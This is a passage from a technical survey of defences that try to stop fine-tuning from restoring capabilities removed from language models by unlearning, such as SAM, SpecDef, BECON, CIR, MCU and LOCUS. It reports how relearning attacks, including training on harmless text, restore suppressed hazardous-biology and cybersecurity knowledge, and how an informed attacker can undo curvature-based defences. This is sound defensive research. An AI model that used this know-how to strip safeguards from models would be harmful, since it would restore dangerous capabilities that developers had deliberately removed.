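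When $\kappa$ is large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the guarantee improves slowly. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a large condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient.

The quadratic loss used earlier shows why. In each row below, the attacker uses a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ and wants to reverse an edit that lies along a single direction:

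| Condition number | Steepest curvature | Curvature along the edit | Steps to remove 99% of the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Making the loss a hundred times flatter in every direction, as in the second row, doesn't help the developer, because the attacker can raise the learning rate a hundredfold. A steep direction doesn't help either if the edit lies along it. The attack is slow only when the attacker has to move along a flat direction while a steep one limits the learning rate.

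### Flattening the loss around the edit

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small hostile change to the weights and train the model to withstand it. Let $\ell_u$ be an unlearning loss such as NPO's, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and let $\ell_r$ be the retain loss with weight $\lambda$. Their objective is

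$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_u(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The inner maximisation finds the weight change $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$ that best undoes the forgetting. The outer minimisation searches for weights that still suppress the capability after that change. This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models do well on new data.

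Over a short distance the worst change points along the gradient, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_u(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_u(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_u(\theta)\|$$

SAM therefore favours weights where the suppression is strong and the gradient is small. The connection with curvature comes from differentiating the gradient's length, which gives $Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $\ell_u$ and $v$ is the gradient's direction. At a minimum, the two terms of the objective's gradient only have to cancel, so Fan and colleagues' conclusion that SAM drives $Hv$ towards zero does not strictly follow. In practice, the algorithm takes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the unperturbed ones, without ever computing the Hessian.

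They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing:

- **Randomised smoothing** averages the unlearning loss over random weight changes instead of using the worst one.
- **Gradient penalty** adds the length of the gradient to the loss directly.
- **Curvature regularisation** penalises how much the gradient changes over a short distance.
- **Weight averaging** combines the weights from several points in the unlearning run.

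They applied each to NPO on Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the edited models on a few texts from the biology forget set. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scores about 64%, and, in the last column, accuracy on MMLU before the attack:

| Method | Before the attack | 20 texts, 1 epoch | 60 texts, 1 epoch | 20 texts, 3 epochs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
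| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| With randomised smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| With curvature regularisation | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| With gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

Every kind of smoothing helped, and SAM helped most. But even with SAM, sixty texts were enough to bring back most of the knowledge. SAM also improved gradient difference and RMU, although RMU stayed weaker than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU is weaker because it edits only three layers, while the attacker can train all of them.

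The MMLU scores are low. RMU kept 57% in the same experiments, so NPO had lowered the model's score by more than ten points. Plain NPO did similar damage, and the model still recovered the suppressed capability quickly, so the damage does not explain SAM's advantage. The damage does make the method awkward to use. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that the general ability of models trained with NPO and SAM tends to drop to nearly zero after a certain number of unlearning steps.

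The radius $\rho$ also needs tuning. Fan and colleagues used 0.01, while 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. All of these radii are tiny compared with the distance an attack can move the weights. In a model with seven billion weights, one full step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move the weights by up to about 0.8, which is eighty times the radius Fan and colleagues used. SAM's protection must therefore come from flatness that happens to extend well beyond the region it trains on.

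*SAUL* (2026) uses a similar objective, which keeps the forget loss high even at the nearby point where recovery is easiest. It cautions that robustness to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes methods of this kind as largely empirical, because nobody yet understands well why unlearned models relearn so easily.

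The comparison of defences at five learning rates, discussed earlier, also included a model edited with NPO and SAM. The attack, at its best learning rate, took about 43 steps to bring this model above 60% on WMDP biology, compared with 40 for the model edited with NPO alone. This attack used about a thousand exam questions instead of a few dozen texts. SAM seems to help when the attacker has very little data or trains very briefly, and hardly at all otherwise.

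### Making the loss too steep to train on

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* introduces SpecDef (spectral deformation), which raises the curvature of a finished model without changing its outputs. For example, in the two-weight model from the previous section, with output $abx$, multiplying $a$ by 1,000 and dividing $b$ by 1,000 leaves every output the same. But the curvature along $b$, which is $a^2$, rises from 1 to a million, and the highest stable learning rate falls from 1 to 0.000002.

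In a real network, SpecDef works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix $W$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $W$ stretches its input in each of several directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and adds a second matrix that compensates:

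$$W = \big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}\big)$$

The product is still $W$, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Fine-tuning, however, now adjusts the two factors separately.

The link to the Hessian comes from how layers interact. Part of the Hessian describes how the gradient for one layer changes when the weights of another layer move. If a weight matrix $B$ sits between those layers, that part can take the form $ABC$, where $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The paper proves that

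$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ q_1 q_2\; s_A\, s_C\; \sigma_1(B)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$ at chosen ranks. The factors $q_1$ and $q_2$ measure how closely the main directions of neighbouring matrices align, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for perfect alignment. Unless one of the other factors is zero, a developer can make the steepest curvature as high as they want by enlarging $\sigma_1(B)$. In a tiny attention network, raising one matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 5,000 raised the steepest curvature of the network's output from about 2.5 to about 7,600.

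The developer aims to make training unstable at every learning rate high enough to have an effect. Many language models learn nothing useful at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$, partly because the updates become so small that they are lost to rounding.

The main experiments changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on four general benchmarks moved by at most one point, even when $\alpha$ was a billion. SpecDef's developers then fine-tuned a version of the model that had already been through ELM, another unlearning method. Without SpecDef, its accuracy on WMDP biology passed 60% within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every run at all five learning rates diverged, usually within about ten steps, and accuracy stayed near 20%.

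They repeated the test on GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Rate $10^{-4}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-4}$ | Rate $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | 580 steps, 61% | 236 steps, 62% | 193 steps, 62% |
| 1,000 | 16 steps, 67%, some runs diverged | 10 steps, 57%, some runs diverged | all runs diverged |
| 10,000 | all runs diverged | all runs diverged | all runs diverged |

A steep direction speeds up training if the attacker's learning rate is low enough. In the middle row, at the lowest rate, the model with a multiplier of 1,000 reached the target about 36 times faster than the unmodified one. The two-weight model behaves the same way. If fine-tuning has to raise its slope from 1 to 2, a single step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is enough when $a=1000$ and $b=0.001$, but the same step changes almost nothing when $a=b=1$.

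Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful questions gave a similar result. At the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model took 293 steps to pass the target score of 60%. With a multiplier of $\alpha=10{,}000$, the average score was 62% after about 13 steps, though at least one run diverged. Only a multiplier of a million made every run diverge at every learning rate. A developer who sets the multiplier too low may therefore speed up the fine-tuning they meant to prevent.

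In these tests, a run counted as "diverged" once perplexity on ordinary text had doubled. The developers then stopped the run and counted it as a success for the defence. This is reasonable if the attacker wants a working model, but some of those runs might have recovered with more training.

Three optimisers that take account of curvature all diverged once the multiplier was large enough. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and adjust the steps to suit, while Muon evens out the size of an update across directions. Every run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000 with Sophia and at 10,000 with AdaHessian. Muon did best, reaching the target in about 140 steps at its highest learning rate and a multiplier of 1,000. This was faster than on the model without SpecDef, but every Muon run diverged at 100,000.

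SpecDef's developers give two reasons why it also slows optimisers that account for curvature. Most of the curvature it adds is in interactions between weights, which optimisers miss if they estimate curvature separately for each weight. Even Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, slows down when the curvature varies quickly as the weights change, which it does after SpecDef. The developers tested this on a network small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained to separate two intertwined spirals of points. SpecDef lowered the network's accuracy from 84% to 62% with KFAC, a curvature-aware optimiser, and from 81% to 65% with Adam.

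### Resistance without suppression

SpecDef leaves a model's capabilities in place. Llama's score on the WMDP questions moved by at most 0.1 points after the change, so a model that could answer questions about hazardous biology still can. The developers also applied SpecDef to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any unlearning. At $\alpha=10{,}000$ every fine-tuning run again diverged, so the model was hard to train whether or not anyone had suppressed the target capability.

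Most of the edits discussed so far suppress a capability without making it hard to relearn. SpecDef makes relearning hard but does not suppress the capability. If it is applied to a Llama model that still has its hazardous biology knowledge, an attacker can get that knowledge without fine-tuning. A developer who wants both properties has to suppress the capability with another method first, as in the ELM experiment.

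SpecDef also blocks training on any data, harmless data included. Someone who wants to adapt the model to medical records or a minority language will see training diverge just as an attacker would, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing open weights.

### Steepness for one task and not another

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tried to make training slow only on harmful data. They studied a simple case. A model turns each input into features, and the attacker keeps those features fixed and trains only a linear predictor on top of them. If the features are also a linear function of the input, with matrix $\theta$, and the attacker uses a squared-error loss, the Hessian is

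$$H = \theta^{\top}K\theta,\qquad K = X^{\top}X$$

up to a constant factor. $X$ holds the attacker's inputs, so $K$ records which input directions vary most and which vary together. The harmful task and the permitted task have different matrices $K$ but share $\theta$. In the paper's definition, a model is immunised if $\theta$ makes the condition number much larger for the harmful task, does not raise it for the permitted one, and keeps the permitted task's performance.

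Whether such a $\theta$ exists depends on the data. If the two matrices $K$ have the same main directions in the same order, no choice of $\theta$ can slow one task and speed up the other. This is a problem for the cases that matter most, since hazardous and ordinary biology have much in common.

To find a suitable $\theta$, Zheng and colleagues add a penalty on the Hessian of each task. For a harmful-task Hessian $S$ with $k$ non-zero singular values, the penalty is

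$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\|S\|_F^2-\frac12\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $\|S\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values. The denominator is half the difference between their average square and the smallest square, so the penalty shrinks as the singular values spread out. A matching penalty pulls the permitted task's values together.

On a dataset of house prices, the method increased the condition number of the "harmful" task, predicting the sale price, by a factor of 19 and cut the other task's to about a twentieth of its original value. On handwritten digits, it succeeded for all 90 pairs of tasks, while optimising the condition numbers directly failed for 32.

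The effect was smaller on ResNet-18, a non-linear image classifier. The harmful task was recognising car models, and the permitted task was ImageNet classification. The condition number rose by a factor of 2.4, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, the condition number rose by a factor of 7.9 and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly.

The setting makes the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker with a linear predictor and a squared-error loss can skip gradient descent and compute the exact solution with a textbook formula. An attacker with open weights can also retrain the features as well as the predictor.

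### Whether flat and steep can work together

SAM flattens the unlearning loss around the edited weights, so that small changes to those weights do little to restore the capability. SpecDef steepens the loss on all data, along directions that cap the learning rate. The table at the start of this section suggests that a defence needs both, because an attacker can raise the learning rate if the loss is only flattened, and steepening alone may even speed up the attack.

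Experiments on earlier defences support the first half of this. SpecDef's developers found that the weight matrices of models defended with RepNoise, RMU, TAR, NPO and other methods had almost the same singular values as the original model's. None of these methods had made the loss steeper overall. In runs where RepNoise, NPO and gradient difference did resist fine-tuning, training had settled into a region of very small gradients, where the loss barely changed.

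When the developers raised the curvature slightly, most of the models that had resisted relearning for 510 steps at a low learning rate relearned the capability in 23 to 196 steps. The unedited model also trained faster, taking 20 steps instead of 100, so part of the change was due to faster training in general. The result is consistent with the idea that these defences depend on flatness, but does not prove it.

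The effects of flatness and steepness also seem to be cumulative. When SpecDef was applied with a multiplier of 1,000 after gradient difference, every run diverged at every learning rate. With the same multiplier after ELM, which on its own resists relearning much less, some runs at the lowest learning rate did not diverge.

Nguyen and colleagues put the two ideas into one bound. Let $G_t$ be how far the attacker's loss still is above its minimum after $t$ steps. For a bowl-shaped loss and a sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$,

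$$G_{t+1}\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{t+1}G_0\;-\;\frac{\eta}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^{t-i}\|\nabla\ell(\theta_i)\|^2$$

Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one limits how quickly the attacker can succeed. The gap stays large if the condition number is large and the gradients along the way are small. A region with small gradients and a high loss is a plateau. In a bowl-shaped loss, the squared gradient norm is at least $2\sigma_{\min}G_t$, so a plateau far above the minimum requires a very flat direction. A very flat direction can also make the condition number large.

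Their method, BECON, trains for both. One term takes a short trial step towards relearning and penalises any improvement it brings. Two further terms use the gradients of small batches as a proxy for curvature that takes little compute, shrinking the smallest and enlarging the largest. The proxy is rough, so it is hard to know how much the true condition number changes. The terms also conflict, since large batch gradients can leave the overall gradient small only if they partly cancel.

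An ablation separates their effects. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and counted how often it then gave harmful answers:

| Defence | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% |
| With the curvature terms | 20.1% |
| With the plateau term | 10.4% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% |

The plateau accounted for most of the resistance to relearning, and the curvature terms helped much more when combined with it. In relearning tests on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on sixty texts from the forget set raised an NPO-edited model's score on WMDP biology to 63%, but only to 36% when the edit included BECON. Fan and colleagues' SAM version reached 55% with the same number of texts, although the two papers' attacks may differ in other ways.

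BECON's protection weakens with longer training. When the attacker used only harmful data, the share of harmful answers was 1% after five epochs, 3% after ten, 27% after twenty and 50% after fifty. Raising the learning rate fivefold instead of training longer increased the share from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also lowered the model's scores on two tests of general reasoning by three to five points.

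### What an informed attacker can undo

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also proves a limit on its own approach. An attacker who recognises that a developer has raised the curvature can restore fast training, but this requires a larger model. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the developer raised the curvature, so even a thousandfold increase adds comparatively little to the size of the model.

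The developers measured the overhead of undoing SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, after applying the method to nearly all its layers. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters as the original model had, a million required six times as many, and ten million required ten times. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A hobbyist could easily manage that for a model this small. A tenfold increase in the size of a very large model would deter many attackers, though not a government.

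The proof assumes that the network is a chain of weight matrices and activation functions, that its inputs are bounded, and that the activation functions do not amplify differences or have large first or second derivatives. Standard transformers satisfy similar conditions. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so the result covers SpecDef and every other defence that slows training by raising the curvature without changing the network's outputs.

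The paper also concludes, more broadly, that any method that works by slowing harmful training is open to the same attack. This conclusion rests on an informal argument that the alternatives, such as trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum or moving the weights far away, do not work. The theorem does not cover encryption or hardware that blocks altered weights from running. It also does not cover defences based on flatness, though the experiments above suggest that these are easier to undo.

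An attacker who undoes SpecDef can train the model at normal speed again. If an edit has removed the information itself, or the model never learned it, the attacker still has to find the data and teach it to the model.

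## Which internal representations the edit changes

Training on harmless text can restore a suppressed capability. Ten general-biology texts restored it in the RMU-edited model described at the start, and Deeb and Roger undid the unlearning of business questions by fine-tuning on chemistry. Curvature affects how fast the weights move, but it doesn't explain why text on a different subject would move them back towards the suppressed capability.

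Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that most edits damage internal features that the target facts share with ordinary text. In their explanation, fine-tuning on ordinary text repairs those features, because the model needs them to predict that text, and this also brings back the facts.

### How an edit to one fact reaches another

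Training can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by weakening the link between France and Paris, but also by damaging what the model knows about capitals or its habit of giving an answer after "is".

Sondej and Yang computed the weight update that makes Llama-3.2-1B unlearn a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France, and compared it with the updates for other sentences. Its cosine similarity with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84%. For the Paris sentence in German it was 54%, and in Russian 16%. The update therefore overlapped more with the one for a fact about Spain than with those for the same fact in other languages. For facts about salt or diamonds, the similarity was around 8%. These figures compare the directions of updates and don't measure how often the model answers questions about Spain incorrectly after unlearning.

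The overlap comes from the way a network computes its updates. Suppose a module multiplies its incoming activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the module's output. One step of gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta\,g a^{\top}$. For another input $b$, the module's output then changes by

$$-\eta\,g\,(a\cdot b)$$

so the side effect is proportional to the overlap between the two sets of activations.

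As a simplified example, suppose the activations $a$ for France and $b$ for Spain share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, orthogonal to everything else. Then $a\cdot a=10$ and $a\cdot b=9$, so an edit that shifts the output for France shifts the output for Spain by 90% as much. If an attacker retrains on Spain, using no text about France, until the output for Spain is correct again, 90% of that correction carries over to France and cancels 81% of the original shift there.

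If the edit uses only the part of the representation specific to France, the model's output for Spain does not change. Retraining on Spain then has no error to correct, so it leaves the edit in place.

### The 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang studied how damage relates to recovery in 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP cybersecurity questions. They split each run at the point where the retain loss rose above 100.1% of its starting value, then put every edited model through the same fine-tuning attack. Accuracy recovered at most to its level at the split. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that happened after the split, but not the forgetting before it.

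They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so the runs that support it are the same ones they used to choose it. All 50 runs used variants of their own method, with different losses and settings, and a better-tuned attack might change the threshold.

Sondej and Yang think Deeb and Roger's threshold allowed too much damage, and that this explains why they recovered almost everything. Deeb and Roger accepted up to a 5% drop in accuracy, which is not directly comparable to Sondej and Yang's limit of a 0.1% rise in loss. But under the 0.1% limit, neither gradient difference nor circuit breakers lowered accuracy on the target questions by more than one point, so these methods could remove very little without doing more damage.

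### How CIR works

CIR is designed to unlearn without crossing the threshold. It edits only the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each token separately and seem to hold most factual knowledge.

1. Run the forget texts through the model. For each MLP module, record the incoming activations and the gradients that arrive at its output.
2. Find what the recorded vectors have in common. This means their average and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most.
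3. On the next pass, remove the part of each activation that lies along the average and the first 24 components. Do the same for each gradient, with 36 components.
4. Multiply the remaining activations and gradients together to get the weight update, and apply it.
5. Recompute the common directions after every pass, because they drift as the weights change.

With $m$ for the average scaled to length 1 and $v_i$ for the principal components, the third step for an activation is

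$$a' = a-(a\cdot m)\,m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The method assumes that whatever is common to many texts is irrelevant to any particular fact. It worked about equally well with anywhere from 12 to 48 components.

Earlier methods such as MUDMAN filter individual weights. But an update is a product of activations and gradients, so the damage runs along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. In the Paris example, blocking rows and columns instead of individual weights cut the ratio of damage to intended forgetting from 33% to 5%. CIR removes whole directions, because one number in an activation can help represent several things.

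Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a loss they call MLP breaking. It penalises the dot product between a module's current output and its original output until the two are at right angles. Circuit breakers penalise the cosine similarity instead, but training can also lower this by adding a large random vector, which damages other abilities.

For the main test, they selected 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions with short answers and had GPT-4.1 write three plain sentences stating each fact. They used a fifth of the questions for development and the rest for the results. Following Deeb and Roger's method, the attacker trained for 100 epochs on 80% of the unlearned facts, and the test covered the other 20%. They took the highest point on a smoothed relearning curve as the result.

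Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once it had raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.1%, but let the other methods raise it by up to 3%. CIR still lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best other method on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the other methods barely lowered accuracy. When Sondej and Yang let CIR raise the loss by 1%, resistance to the attack improved only slightly, although the probability of producing the forgotten answers kept falling.

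### Which changes survive an attack

Zeguan Xiao and colleagues measured directly what relearning repairs, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP outputs on the forget set. They then compared the outputs of the original model, $h_o$, with those after unlearning, $h_u$, and after relearning, $h_r$. The recovery ratio for component $v_k$ is

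$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\;v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\;v_k\rangle}$$

A ratio of 1 means that relearning reversed the whole change along that component, and 0 means that the change survived.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, the few along which the outputs vary most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of this change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor components. This held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, and for both full and low-rank fine-tuning.

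Xiao and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the recovery ratio after $T$ steps:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps of relearning reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component, they reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90% there would take a thousand steps. The derivation treats the network's response to weight changes as linear and assumes that the attacker's texts have the same dominant components as the forget set.

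Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the dominant components from the activations before it computes the loss. CIR filters the updates instead, so a developer can use both. Xiao and colleagues reran CIR themselves, which provides absolute scores for an attack of the same kind. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after the attack:

| Method | Cybersecurity (originally 57.6%) | Biology (originally 64.0%) |
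|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0%, then 52.0% | 29.1%, then 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |

CIR accounts for most of the resistance, and MCU helps little without CIR. Different starting scores could explain part of the improvement from adding MCU to CIR, so Xiao and colleagues also compared cybersecurity models that both started at about 24% accuracy. The attack raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

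A further control supports the focus on dominant components. When the researchers instead removed 32 middle-ranking components or 32 random directions, accuracy after the cybersecurity attack was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to CIR gave an accuracy of 28.5% on cybersecurity, better than MCU, and 31.4% on biology, worse than MCU. Avoiding dominant components in the loss is therefore not the only way to improve on CIR.

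### LOCUS and slower recovery

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) introduced LOCUS, a method that selects what to edit by comparing pairs of prompts on the same technical topic, one hazardous and one harmless.

For a pair of prompts, LOCUS copies a module's activations from one prompt's run into the other's, and vice versa, and keeps the modules where this most affects the score for the correct answer. In those modules, it finds the directions in which the paired activations differ most. It removes the parts of these directions that overlap with those ordinary text uses, then weakens the weights' response to what remains. Finally, it trains about 1% of the weights in those modules for a hundred steps to raise the forget loss, using updates that should have little effect on other abilities.

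On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent reached 39.8% but kept only 87.4%. Das and Roy then fine-tuned the edited models with LoRA on 100 biology samples. The original model scored 64.8% on the biology test:

| Updates | Gradient ascent | Representation-based baseline | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
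| 10 | 52.4% | 48.2% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The LOCUS model was 12.3 points below the gradient-ascent model after 10 updates, but only 6.1 points below it after 100. Das and Roy therefore describe recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct biology answers from the model's activations. After gradient ascent, the probe was still right about 67% of the time in the middle layers. After LOCUS, it was right about 31.5% of the time there, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a hundred updates restored most of the capability, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the weights have lost the information.

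CIR and LOCUS treat common features in nearly opposite ways. CIR removes what the forget texts share from its updates, so it edits what is particular to each fact. LOCUS protects features that ordinary text uses but edits those that hazardous prompts share. On Qwen3-8B, eight directions accounted for about 76% of the differences between hazardous and harmless prompts. An attacker who trains the model on other hazardous questions probably repairs these same directions, which may be why recovery continues. Das and Roy did not test CIR or MCU, and the models and attacks differ too much to rank the methods by their published scores.

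### Other explanations for the recovery

In the BLUR benchmark (2025), relearning texts closer to the forgotten topic restored more of the forgotten knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues attributed much of this difference to the test's design. The sets of texts differed in size, so one epoch meant more updates for some than for others, and recovery sometimes peaked partway through training. When the researchers trained on every set for the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery each reached, most of the advantage of closer texts disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

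Yoon and colleagues think relearning depends more on shared sentence structure than on shared topic. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The target was those ten authors' full names, and the TOFU questions about full names all have nearly the same wording. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on other questions about the same ten authors restored none of the names, even though the names appear in those texts. Retraining on questions about different authors' full names restored the ten names within a few updates.

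Judging by the losses, unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase that introduces each answer more than the name itself. This may explain why the names came back when retraining on the same phrase restored it. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning for 50 steps, relearning restored no names. Unlearning with the paraphrases also did less damage to knowledge of the other authors.

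The effect may be smaller for real documents, which are much less uniform than TOFU's questions. The researchers also measured syntax mainly by counting single-character edits, which depend on shared words as well as shared grammar.

**Newly formed inhibiting neurons.** *Erase or Hide?* suggests that unlearning mostly preserves the neurons that support an answer and creates others that oppose it. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. After unlearning in Llama-3.2-3B, negative influence had grown more than positive influence had shrunk. This growth was mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model uses.

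They also compared how the intermediate layers ranked the correct answer against a random wrong one. After gradient difference, some layers ranked the correct answer above the wrong one only about 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A model that ranks the correct answer lower this consistently must still have information about it.

Next, they added a penalty on new negative influence and retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the remaining forgotten facts rose from zero to 48% in models unlearned with ordinary gradient difference, but only to 15% with the penalty. On TOFU, the penalty made no difference when they retrained the models on ordinary instructions.

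The experiments that trained edited models on ordinary instructions and tested them on real-world facts are harder to interpret. Each question had three options, and the test included only questions that the edited model had answered wrongly. Guessing again at random would raise accuracy from zero to about 33%, and no edited version of Llama scored higher than that after training on 1,000 ordinary instructions. In Qwen-2.5, the gradient-ascent version reached 64%, which guessing cannot explain.

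**Layered inhibitory circuits.** *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor for the whole forget set, so disabling it for some facts releases the others as well. Its method is meant to create several inhibitors by splitting the forget set at random into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while training to keep C, and finally unlearns all three.

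In a small classifier of points on a plane, where the data to be forgotten had only two parts, A and B, relearning B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A still restored B almost completely. In Zephyr-7B edited with RMU, relearning B restored C but not A. The protection therefore depends on which facts the attacker has. It was also weaker when the attacker trained on raw text instead of exam questions, which raised recovery of earlier parts from later ones by ten points on average.

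### What would separate the explanations

The experiment by Qian and colleagues rules out topic and syntax as complete explanations. Because they split the facts at random, A and C should resemble B equally in subject and wording. Yet relearning B restored only C, so the order of unlearning must have determined which set was restored.

A fuller test would take one edited model and retrain copies of it on four sets of text that combine the same or a different topic with the same or a different sentence structure, for equal numbers of steps. The researchers would also try to restore the facts without any training, by changing activations directly. The explanations predict different results:

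| Explanation | Text that should restore most | Direct change that should restore the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged shared features | Any text with the same dominant components | Resetting those components to their original values |
| Topical overlap | Text on the same subject | None in particular |
| Shared syntax | The same sentence patterns on any subject | Supplying the stock opening of the answer |
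| Inhibitors | Text that activates the same inhibitor | Switching off the neurons that became inhibitory |

Nobody seems to have run all of these on one model. Jain and colleagues came close to the last one when they revived an old task by setting a single weight to zero, but they did so in a small transformer that contained a compiled program.

More than one explanation may be right. An inhibitor has to respond to something in the input. If it responds to a common feature, such as a stock phrase, harmless text with that feature will activate it too. Training on that text would weaken the inhibitor and let the model produce the forgotten facts again.

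### Little damage does not mean a short edit

CIR's results favour edits that disturb the model as little as possible, while Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted relearning better when the edit had moved their weights further. Both findings can hold because an edit can move the weights far and still do little damage, as the example of France and Spain shows. To shift the output for France by one unit, an edit that uses all of France's activations needs a weight change of length $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. An edit that uses only the part specific to France needs a length of 1. This selective edit is about three times as long, but it leaves Spain untouched and survives retraining on Spain.

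Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from curvature. In their approximation, the loss curves most along weight directions that combine a dominant component of the activations with a dominant component of the gradients. CIR removes both components, so its updates stay in flatter directions. According to the earlier derivation, edits in flatter directions are longer and slower to reverse. CIR may therefore move the weights quite far, but Sondej and Yang don't report the distance, only the damage to other text.

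The experiments also differ in other ways. Siddiqui and colleagues attacked small image classifiers for ten epochs, mainly with retained images, while Sondej and Yang attacked a far larger language model for 100 epochs with facts related to the forgotten ones.

The classifiers that best withstood relearning also did worst on ordinary test images, so the 0.1% threshold cannot hold in general. This may be because the unlearning methods had already trained those classifiers at length on the retain set, which would have left little for an attack with the same images to repair.

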